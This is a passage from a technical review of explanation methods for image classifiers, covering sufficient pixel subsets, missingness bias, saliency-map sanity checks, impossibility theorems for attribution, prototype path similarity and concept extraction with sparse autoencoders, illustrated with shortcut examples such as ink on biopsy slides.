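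Four people tried to classify 100 of the reduced images and got 19.2% right, when guessing would give 10%. The networks had classified all 100 correctly with at least 99% confidence.

Carter and colleagues use the term overinterpretation for cases where a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people can see nothing meaningful. It also occurred on ImageNet, where the network Inception v3 needed an average of only 9.14% of the image to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were concentrated near the borders. In one photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

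These pixels could reflect a real pattern in the photographs or be an artifact of the search. Carter and colleagues tested this by training new networks on the subsets alone. On CIFAR-10, a new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy on the test subsets, compared with 51.3% for one trained and tested on random pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, while the standard version reached 77.5% on full images. They conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals that mean nothing to people.

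This is good evidence, but it may overstate how much information the pixels themselves hold. The search chose them using a network that had seen the whole image, so the positions of the remaining pixels may help reveal the class. Comparing them with random subsets does not rule this out, because random positions carry no such hint. The subsets also seem to depend on the particular network. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained separately on the same full photographs, reached only 25.8% on them. Carter and colleagues suggest this is because there are many valid patterns and each network learns different ones.

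The search procedure also affects the picture. For one network, the surviving pixels clustered along the bottom edge because of how the program broke ties. A faster version of the search found different subsets that were also sufficient, so a picture of one subset shouldn't be read as the only evidence.

The size of a sufficient subset is also hard to interpret. Within a single CIFAR-10 network, misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones, which suggests that a small subset is a warning sign. But *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* found that larger models tend to have smaller sufficient subsets than smaller models. Subset size is therefore a poor way to compare models, and Carter and colleagues declined to use it for that.

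Without a smoothness penalty, the search for a mask may find pixels that are enough for the classifier but that nobody can interpret. With the penalty, it finds a compact region that people can recognise, even if the classifier would have been just as confident without any recognisable part of it. Carter and colleagues warn that methods biased towards what people expect may make a model seem to behave as intended. Running the search both ways takes little effort and at least shows how much of the mask's tidiness comes from the penalty.

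### What the baseline adds

Every mask also depends on what the program fills the hidden areas with. A classifier processes a black rectangle as another shape, even though the rectangle is meant to represent missing content. For example, filling a pen line on a biopsy slide with black leaves a line of the same shape in the image.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches of 16 by 16 pixels in each photograph, a ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The model classified a flatworm, for example, as a crossword or a jigsaw puzzle. The predictions changed quickly even when the team removed the least relevant patches first, and with a quarter of the image gone they had little to do with the original subject.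 The team calls this missingness bias.

They then examined how it affects explanations, mostly using LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each region contributes. They ran LIME with eight different colours to fill the hidden regions. For the ResNet-50, the regions ranked highest with one colour agreed with those ranked highest with another hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

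A common way to check an explanation is to remove the regions it ranks highest and count how many predictions change. On the ResNet-50, removing regions chosen at random changed about as many predictions as removing those chosen by LIME. The same happened with masks from Fong and Vedaldi's deletion method, which the team ran with a black baseline. A falling score after blacking out a region is therefore weak evidence that the region mattered. This doesn't prove that the masks were wrong, because the check itself uses black patches and has the same bias.

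Both mask papers used blur for most of their results. Blur reduced the bias but did not remove it, and it also leaves some of the information in place. Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the subjects of completely blurred photographs. A blurred pen line becomes a blue smear, which the classifier may still respond to.

Vision transformers allow a cleaner solution because an experimenter can leave out some image patches without filling the gaps. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested kept most of its original predictions when they did this, and LIME's rankings for it then clearly outperformed random ones. They found that training other networks with half of the patches blacked out also worked. But this training produces a different network, and findings about it may not hold for the one the hospital will use.

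*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (March 2026) proposes a remedy that requires less work, a linear correction to the class scores that leaves the network unchanged. The paper calls the bias "superficial" because this correction was enough to mitigate it in the experiments, but notes that the bias may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. If an analyst has a realistic way to fill the removed part of an image, such as the artificial skin that Nauta and colleagues painted over calibration patches, that is probably still the better choice for a suspected shortcut.

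### Gradient maps and the randomisation tests

Many attribution maps need no baseline because they don't hide any part of the image. The simplest shows the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass through the network, while the mask searches above took 300 and 1,600 steps. But the effect of a tiny change may be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. In the horse example, if the animal contributed 4.1 and the watermark 4, the gradient for the watermark would be zero.

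Several methods modify the gradient. Integrated Gradients averages it along a straight path from a baseline image b to the real image x, and so brings the baseline back:

IG = (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c(b + α(x − b))/∂x dα

GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which makes its map coarser. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network, and its pictures are often the sharpest.

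In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what the network has learned. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the map at each stage with the original. For Inception v3 this took 17 stages. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed the same even after all the trained weights had been replaced.

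The second test used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has not learned what a zero looks like, but guided backpropagation still marked most of the handwritten zero as positive evidence.

After several stages of randomisation, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, although its positive and negative values no longer had any relation to the original ones. The outline remained because the formula multiplies by the image. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some of these maps. The outline of a tumour in a map may therefore reflect only edges in the slide.

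*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the images. When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed. In a photograph with one object on a plain background, almost any map will highlight the object, whether or not the network is trained. A method that failed the original test may therefore still be useful on more complicated images.

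Researchers still use the randomisation test, usually as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the test's shortcomings but reports that randomising the last three layers of a network barely changes the maps from one of the paper's own methods, with a rank correlation of about 1.00 between the maps before and after. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a new kind of soft mask, compares masks from trained and random networks on 100 photographs. Their overlap, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by either mask, averaged 0.042.

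That figure is reassuring, but two unrelated masks would score about the same if each covered 8% of the image. Fong and colleagues likewise found that their masks changed when they randomised the weights. Passing this test shows that a mask depends on the network, which is a minimum requirement. In the horse example, a mask that showed only the animal would also pass.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

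The randomisation tests can rule out a bad method, but they can't certify a good one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what anyone can infer from an attribution even when the method works exactly as designed. Their result covers methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the model's output for the image minus its average output for the baseline.
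- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, another widely used method. SHAP adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

A model might have a single feature, the brightness of a watermark, and give a score of 0 at the baseline brightness of 0 and 2 at the actual brightness of 0.8. Completeness requires the attribution to be 2 − 0 = 2, whether the score levelled off before 0.8, is still rising there, or peaked earlier and is now falling. Making the watermark slightly brighter would leave the score unchanged in the first case, raise it in the second and lower it in the third.

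The theorem generalises this. It assumes that features vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes being asked about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough: near the image a model may behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and farther away it may follow simple functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks easily meet this condition. Now take any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours, such as "sensitive to the watermark" and "insensitive to it". Then

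specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates are for the worst case among the possible models. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a dependence that exists, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that there is none. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem covers only what a user can guarantee without further knowledge of the model. Some attributions may still be correct, and real training may favour models for which attributions work better, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks. They retrained 10 networks on each of three image datasets and tried to predict from the attributions how the output would respond to changes in single pixels. SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and LIME were all close to random guessing. However, a single pixel is a much smaller feature than a watermark, so the experiment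 does not show that attributions would do equally badly on whole regions.

The theorem also doesn't cover what would happen if someone removed the watermark completely, back to the baseline. In the one-feature example, the attribution of 2 correctly predicts the effect of complete removal, but with several features an attribution may not. In the horse photograph, SHAP gives 2 to the animal and 2 to the watermark, although removing either one alone changes nothing. Here the attribution is a poor guide to a single deletion, but it does reveal the watermark, which the smallest sufficient mask would have hidden.

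Learned masks are not complete and linear attributions, so the theorem does not apply to them. They may still be unreliable, however. Bilodeau and colleagues note that nobody had established mathematically when such methods are reliable.

Later theory has made it harder to settle disputes by comparing methods. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so agreement between two methods that share those axioms is weak evidence that either is right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that when methods disagree, asking which is correct is "usually ill-posed", because the methods define a missing feature differently and compare the image with different baselines. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no complete ranking of them can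 be both faithful to the model and stable. Shortcuts are likely to involve such correlations. For example, if nearly every malignant slide has ink on it, two equally accurate networks may rely on ink to very different degrees, and a ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about at least one.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a watermark of 10 pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs of the model would detect more than 90% of cases in which changing the pixels by 5% moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output never changes faster than its input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so searching a whole image this way is impractical. If someone already suspects a pen line, the analyst can treat the entire line as one feature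 and compare two runs per slide, one with the line and one without it.

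## Whether a prototype represents how the model treats real photographs

A classifier may give a class prototype a high score using different internal computations from those it uses on photographs. If so, blue streaks in the prototype for the malignant class would reveal little about how the model classifies real slides.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check whether a prototype represents how the model treats real photographs. Photographs of one class share features, such as paws for cats and wings for aeroplanes. If a network has internal units that respond to paws, most cat photographs should activate them, and so should a good visualisation of "cat".

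### Measuring path similarity

The check runs two images through the classifier and compares the internal activity they cause, layer by layer. Geirhos and colleagues compare the two lists of activations with Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at their order. If no two values in a list are equal, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of activations and d is the difference between a unit's rank in one list and its rank in the other. The same order gives 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1.

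Suppose a layer has four units. A cat photograph activates them at 8, 5, 2 and 1, and a cat prototype at 90, 20, 40 and 5. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4, so Σd² = 2 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The prototype's much larger activations don't affect ρ, because it depends only on the ranks.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports that synthetic images almost always activate a unit about ten times as strongly as natural images. Stopping the optimisation early removes this difference, but the resulting images look no more natural and hardly resemble anything meaningful.

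A raw correlation is hard to interpret because even two photographs of cats may differ a lot. Geirhos and colleagues therefore put it on a scale:

s = (v − u) / (c − u)

Here v is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, c is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and u is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes a cat visualisation and a cat photograph as similarly as it processes two cat photographs. A score of 0 means that the visualisation is no closer to a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza is.

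### The result for Inception-V1

Geirhos and colleagues tested Inception-V1, an older standard network, using visualisations made with Olah's recipe for the units in its last layer, where each unit corresponds to one class. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

Some rise in similarity is expected in the late layers, because the optimisation pushes the image towards a high output there. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activity in these layers does not prove that it arose in the same way. They accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the mismatch continued into middle layers, where Olah and others had described units that respond to parts of objects.

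The sample was small, with 10 classes and 10 visualisations of each. Comparing every class with every other would have taken about 1,800 years, because the largest layer produces 802,816 numbers per image and the network has 138 layers and sub-layers. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Those 802,816 numbers depend on where each feature appears as well as how strongly, so a cat on the left of the frame matches a cat on the right rather poorly. This also lowers the correlation between photographs, which is one reason to use the scale. But it might lower the correlation more for a visualisation that repeats an eye all over the frame.

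A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed because they are unusual images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repeating the comparison with two collections of unfamiliar photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard models, whose accuracy drops by roughly 10 to 15%. NINCO contains only photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activity than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of photographs therefore can't explain the result, although the visualisations may be far stranger than anything in NINCO.

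The experiment covers only one network and one recipe, so it is not evidence that every prototype fails. Geirhos and colleagues say that other networks might give different results.

### The reply from Leap Labs

Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed Leap Labs' prototypes, made the check part of their definition. A prototype's activations should be closer to the average for its class than those of any single photograph, at every layer. They chose 11 classes at random, averaged the activations of 100 photographs from each, and measured how well prototypes and individual photographs matched the averages. Tagade and Rumbelow report these rank correlations, averaged over all layers:

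| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 0.54 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.07 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |

On this scale, these averages give the prototypes scores of about 1.4 on ResNet-18 and 1.6 on InceptionV1, both better than the score for real photographs.

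The new prototypes also scored much higher than those made with the older recipe in the three ResNet-18 examples that the paper shows side by side. The new prototypes scored 0.61 for "mosquito net", 0.53 for "Alaskan malamute" and 0.54 for "flute", while the older ones scored 0.33, 0.22 and 0.31. All three older images fell below the 0.41 average for photographs of the wrong class, which agrees with what Geirhos and colleagues found. These results suggest that the method of generating a prototype strongly affects whether it passes.

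The stricter claim, that prototypes beat photographs at every layer, did not hold. Even after averaging over the classes, the condition on rank correlation held in only 38 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 147 of 224 in InceptionV1. Tagade and Rumbelow also measured the L1 distance, which sums the absolute differences between activations and so accounts for their size. On this measure, prototypes beat the average photograph in 55 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 in InceptionV1. This partly answers the worry that ranks hide abnormally large activations.

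The paper singles out early layers as the place where prototypes are closer to the average than photographs are. This matters because early layers mostly respond to edges and colours, while Geirhos and colleagues were more concerned about the middle and late ones.

The differences are also small. Before scaling, the curves for prototypes, same-class photographs and other photographs lie close together through most of the network and separate only near the end. Dividing by a small gap can make a difference of a few hundredths look large. If the ± figures are the spread across the 11 classes, which the paper does not specify, prototypes lead same-class photographs by about 1.7 standard errors for ResNet-18 and 2.3 for InceptionV1. A class-by-class comparison might show more clearly whether this lead is real.

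Tagade and Rumbelow had also used path similarity to choose their settings, while the older recipe had no such tuning. The test was still partly independent of that tuning, because the goldfish class they tuned on was not among the 11 tested here, and the lead was larger on InceptionV1, a network they had not used for tuning. But a high path similarity score doesn't show that a prototype is better at anything else, such as revealing ink.

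### Why a prototype can beat a photograph

A score above that of real photographs sounds better than it is. Imagine three photographs of academic gowns and a layer with four units, which respond to gowns, walls, trees and crowds. Each photograph shows a gown and one kind of background:

| Image | Gown | Wall | Tree | Crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
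| Photograph 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gown alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gown alone has a rank correlation of 1 with the average, while each photograph has only 0.58. Its correlation is higher because it leaves out what is particular to each photograph, although none of the photographs looks like it.

Geirhos and colleagues compared images in pairs, without averaging, but their method would give the same ranking here. The gown alone has a correlation of 0.58 with each photograph, while the photographs have a correlation of 0 with one another. With either method, an image of what the class has in common can score higher on similarity to the class than any photograph in it.

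Tagade and Rumbelow partly intend this, since they want a prototype to combine the representative features of a class. A hospital also needs to know about unrepresentative features. A prototype can still get an excellent score if it leaves out a wall, or a pen line on a few slides, that sometimes changes the prediction.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. Failing it is evidence against a visualisation, but a misleading visualisation can still pass. In their example, a network is trained on photographs in which all the cows stand on grass, and one of its units responds to the grass but not the cow. If the visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass, it will pass, and the viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

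The check may even favour a less informative image. An image of grass alone would reveal the shortcut, but it would probably score lower because its activations would be less similar to those from a photograph of a cow on grass. Failing the check is a serious problem for the claim that an image shows how the network processes typical photographs, but it matters less if the analyst only wants an unusual image that hints at a shortcut.

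*Feature Accentuation* (2024) raises a similar concern about its own method, which starts from a photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever supports a class. It maximises

f(x) − λ‖A(x) − A(x₀)‖

where f is the class score, A is the internal activity at a chosen layer, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from the photograph's activity. (The program also applies the same random crops and noise to both images.) Conventional visualisations did badly on path similarity, as before. The accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another, which the paper calls "supernatural".

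This success is partly built in, because the penalty pushes the program to keep the internal activity close to that of a real photograph. With λ at zero, the images became more like ordinary visualisations again. With a very large λ, they scored well in early layers and worse in later ones.

The paper also warns that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation. In its example, the program accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana and added features of a school bus, even though this was one of the classes the iguana counted against most strongly. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the original photograph. The paper therefore recommends adding an attribution map.

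### Newer methods and related checks

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 aim directly for natural internal activity, which makes a check of this kind easier to pass and harder to interpret. VITAL matches the distribution of activations in real reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues plotted activity in the second-to-last layer for five dog breeds on a two-dimensional map that places similar activity close together, but they did not report path similarity. Photographs formed a cluster for each breed, and VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters. Images from the Fourier recipe all landed on a single point away from every photograph.

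This agrees with the earlier finding that the Fourier recipe produces unnatural activity, this time in a late layer. But VITAL optimises its images to match the photographs' activations, so their position in the map is stronger evidence that the optimisation worked than that the images explain the classifier.

Internal similarity is not enough, because generated images can be closer to photographs inside the classifier but harder for another model to recognise. Görgün and colleagues found this when they compared VITAL with DeepInversion, an older method that also uses feature statistics. In ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the distribution of DeepInversion's images was closer to that of real images, with a distance of 35.8 against VITAL's 58.8. But CLIP, the separate image-and-text model, recognised only 29.9% of DeepInversion's images, less than half its rate for VITAL's.

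*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures how far visualisations lie from photographs of their class in a network's intermediate layers, and finds that MACO's images lie closer than those made with Olah's recipe. This distance is one of several scores in the paper, which says that no single score is a comprehensive assessment.

*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) starts from a white canvas and adds sparse marks until an image encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, places the canvas close to a target photograph. Gradually blending the marked canvas into the photograph often makes the similarity drop sharply before it recovers. The paper concludes that the encoder can reach the same representation by two distinct internal routes. The drop is not conclusive, because a half-and-half blend is itself an odd image, but it is a good reason not to rely on matching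 outputs alone.

*Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compares real images with generated ones that show the same content, and finds significant differences in the activity of hidden units. Methods such as DEXTER that use an image generator may therefore produce pictures that look like photographs to a person but activate the classifier differently, so their pictures need the path-similarity check too.

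### What a maximum leaves open

Suppose a prototype passed every check and really was the image with the highest possible score. It would still leave most of the classifier's behaviour undetermined. Take two classifiers whose malignant scores depend on abnormal cell shape, a, and ink, b, each between 0 and 1:

- first classifier: 0.9a + 0.1b
- second classifier: 0.1a + 0.9b

Both classifiers have their maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so the prototype for either one shows abnormal cells and ink at full strength. On a slide with abnormal cells and no ink, (1, 0), the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, the second classifier would miss the cancer, and nobody could have predicted this from the prototype.

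Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version. They consider functions whose inputs and outputs all lie between 0 and 1. They assume the user knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest outputs, and what those outputs are, which is more than any real tool provides. The user may apply any rule to predict the output for a new image.

One rule is to always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. Given any rule, for every function there is another with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range.

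The proof uses two simple classifiers. The first classifier's score stays at 0 until the ink reaches half strength, then climbs steadily to 1. The second classifier's score climbs from 0 to 1 by half strength, then stays there. Both score 0 with no ink and 1 with full ink, so any rule based only on these extremes must make the same prediction for both. At half strength their scores are 0 and 1, so the prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

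Knowing more about the function helps only if the extra knowledge is very strong:

| What the user knows about the function | Do the extremes guarantee a better prediction of its values? | Do they show whether a value is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even one trained to minimise error | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
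| It never changes direction (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is convex | Not to arbitrary accuracy | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | No in general | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight line with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A limit on steepness helps because it rules out sudden jumps. If a function climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 and its slope never exceeds 1.2, its value at a distance of 0.9 must lie between 0.88 and 1. Ordinary image classifiers can be much steeper than this, as seen when tiny pixel changes produce noisy prototypes.

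The example with cells and ink belongs to the row for weighted sums. An appendix to the paper states that anyone can recover such a function exactly if its minimum is at (0, 0), but the example disproves this. Correcting this slip adds to the cases in which prediction fails.

For weighted sums, a constraint on the image can restore the missing information. If the optimisation must also satisfy a² + b² = 1, the limit on contrast used earlier, the first classifier's prototype is about (0.99, 0.11) and the second's is (0.11, 0.99), so the relative strength of the ink shows its weight. Geirhos and colleagues note that penalties could help in this way, but this requires knowing that the function is a weighted sum, and a deep network isn't one.

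The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that training tends to produce classifiers that mislead users. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often this happens, but they argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to find. A user might do well with one network and badly with another, without knowing beforehand which kind they have.

They also looked for signs that simpler units are easier to interpret, using earlier data on how well people understood 84 units of Inception-V1. Units whose gradient changed direction less during the first steps of optimisation were somewhat easier to understand (the correlation between the angle of change and the human score was −0.36). A second measure, how far the whole optimisation path strayed from a straight line, showed no relation to the human score. They call this evidence preliminary.

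### Exploration, not confirmation

In reply to the theorem, Tagade and Rumbelow argue that a test set offers no guarantee either. That is true of any individual image, but a test set does support a statistical claim. If 1,000 images are drawn at random from a hospital's slides, the model's measured accuracy will usually be within about three percentage points of its true accuracy on slides from the same source. A prototype provides no such estimate, even for that hospital. Neither a prototype nor the test set establishes how the model will perform at another hospital that uses different ink.

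Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations for exploration, not confirmation. Blue streaks in the malignant prototype are a good reason to remove ink from real slides and see whether the diagnosis changes, but the absence of streaks is not a reason to skip that test. Geirhos and colleagues also advise outside auditors, such as regulators, not to rely on visualisations, because anyone who can alter a model can make its visualisations misleading.

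They also recommend looking at real images that strongly activate the same unit. These images pass the path-similarity check by definition, but the theorem extends to them because two functions can share their five highest points and still differ near those points. The selection can also be unstable. Zhou and colleagues show that a tool that keeps every photograph above a set activation tends to collect mostly borderline examples, so a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them and suggest a different meaning for the feature. An analyst who shows such photographs beside a prototype should therefore try more than one threshold.

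## Whether internal features cause the class score

A mask can locate the evidence for a class without showing what the classifier computes from it. Suppose two slide classifiers, A and B, both have internal features for "blue" and "long curve", and a blue pen line sets both features to 1. Classifier A adds 2 × blue to its malignant score, while classifier B adds 2 × long curve. Masking the line lowers both scores by 2, so this test doesn't distinguish the classifiers. But a green pen line of the same shape would raise B's score by 2 and leave A's unchanged.

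An experimenter can tell A and B apart without green ink. They run the blue-ink slide through the early layers, set the "blue" feature to zero, run the remaining layers and compare the malignant score with the original. A's score falls by 2 and B's stays the same. Finding the features is the hard part, because a trained network has no unit labelled "blue" and many units respond to several unrelated patterns.

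### Splitting activity by matrix factorisation

One solution is to look for patterns of activity across many units. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, do this for one class at a time. Their method collects the images that the classifier assigns to the class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the model and not the labels. It cuts crops from these images, runs them up to a chosen layer, and puts the activity in a table A with one row per crop and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables such that

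A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W

Each column of W is a concept, a fixed pattern across the channels, and U holds the amount of each concept in each crop. If "cells" is the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "ink" is (0, 3, 1), a crop with one unit of cells and two of ink has the activity (2, 6, 3).

To measure how much a concept matters, CRAFT multiplies the amount of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activity, and runs the rest of the network. It does this many times and computes the total Sobol index:

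importance of concept i = (average variance of the score when only i varies) / (variance when all concepts vary)

This intervention changes internal activity to test a concept's effect on the class score. It doesn't test selectivity, because the concept may change other classes' scores too.

The index measures how much a concept contributes to the variance of the score, which can differ from its share of the score itself. If the score is 3m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the random multipliers of two concepts, the variances of the two terms are in the ratio 9 to 1. The importances are therefore 90% and 10%, although the first concept supplies only 75% of the score when both are fully present. A score of 3m₁ − m₂ gives the same importances, so a high importance does not show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

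LENS Project, a website built on this work, lists the ten most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet50. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup, which the site calls a bias. According to the site, an importance of 30% means that a concept contributes 30% of the summed class scores for the images that the model assigns to the class. This is a share of the score, not of its variance, and anyone quoting such a percentage should check which of the two it measures.

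When a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, an ordinary heatmap showed only where the evidence was. CRAFT also suggested what the evidence was, with "dirt" and "ski pants" as the two most influential concepts. People often wear ski pants to shovel snow. However, CRAFT supplies only each pattern and its importance, and people choose the names by looking at image crops.

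Fel and colleagues checked the ranking on more than 100,000 images by removing or adding concepts in order of importance. The class score changed faster than with an older ranking based on gradients. This is useful evidence, though the test somewhat favours the Sobol index because both change the amounts of concepts. The importances are also limited to the rebuilt activity UWᵀ, which leaves out whatever the factorisation failed to capture.

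*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) treats concept importance as a general form of attribution. Concept importance therefore has the same baseline problem as other attribution methods, because setting a concept to zero may produce activity that no real photograph would cause.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a single large dictionary of features for all classes. Let x be the activity at one image patch. The autoencoder computes

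z = max(0, W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d z + b

where z holds the strength of each feature and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the offsets b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σz

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so most entries of z are zero for any given patch. Each feature's column in W_d is the direction it adds to the activity. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) used 24,576 features to rewrite lists of 768 numbers from CLIP, the image-and-text model mentioned earlier.

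An autoencoder is trained without the class score, so it can find a feature that is clear to people but that the classifier hardly uses.

### Active patches and driving patches

Analysts usually name a feature after the patches where it is most active. The name can be wrong in a vision transformer, because each layer mixes information between patches, so the activity at one patch may come from elsewhere in the image.

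Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found such cases in CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP. A feature they call "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but the patches that caused this activation showed spilled pills. The feature responded only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Looking only at the most active patch would not have revealed what the feature responded to.

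To find the patches that drive a feature, Han and colleagues made an attribution map for the feature's activation instead of the class score. Their preferred method, AttnLRP, passes shares of the activation back through the layers to the input patches. They then checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches did not match the attributed ones. Such mismatches were rare before layer 9, and all the early cases involved the class token, an extra list of numbers that represents the whole image. The share was highest at layer 22, at about 14%.

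Even at layer 22, the active patch was a fair guide for most features. With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that labelling features by hand is subjective.

They tested the attributions by starting with a blank image and inserting patches from the original, most important first. Inserting patches in order of attribution restored the feature's activation faster than inserting them in order of activity, with a modest gain even for features that were active in the right place. But a few patches on a blank background make an unusual image, and the network may respond differently to the same patches in a complete photograph. The test also shows only what activates "Despair", not whether "Despair" affects any class score.

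*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) describes a likely reason for the mismatch. In large vision transformers, a few patches with little content, often background, acquire unusually large internal values and hold information about the whole image. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop by a single patch, these values moved to other places, even though the pixels were identical where the two crops overlapped.

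They turned this into an automatic score. For each of the five images that activate a feature most, they make two crops one patch apart and calculate how far the activity in one crop's activation map would have to move to match the other's. They divide this distance by the diagonal of the shared area and average the results. A low score means the feature follows local content, and a high score means it depends on the wider image. This could replace much of the hand labelling, but finding out what drives a high-scoring feature still requires an attribution or an experiment.

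The AI agents in the chest X-ray study described earlier judged each feature by its most active region. If the study's image classifier mixes information in the same way, an agent could approve a feature that is active on the edge of a collapsed lung but driven by a label in the corner of the image.

### Features that respond to an absence

A feature may also depend on something that is missing from the image. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this by an intervention: a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. A network needs only a negative weight and some source of positive activity to build one. For example,

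z = max(0, p − 2q)

where p is the strength of a pattern that excites the unit and q the strength of one that suppresses it. A picture that maximises z contains as much p and as little q as possible. A unit that ignored q and computed only p could have exactly the same picture.

Attribution maps can also miss patterns that count against a class, because they mark only what is in the image and photographs of the class rarely contain those patterns. Hesse and colleagues therefore recommend also generating an image that minimises the unit's value before the cut-off at zero, which brings out q. They further recommend computing attributions for the class on photographs of other classes, where q is likely to appear and get a negative value.

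Hesse and colleagues tested units in the last layer before the class scores are computed. They took the 100 images that activated each unit most, pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner, and measured the average activation:

| Inserted patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
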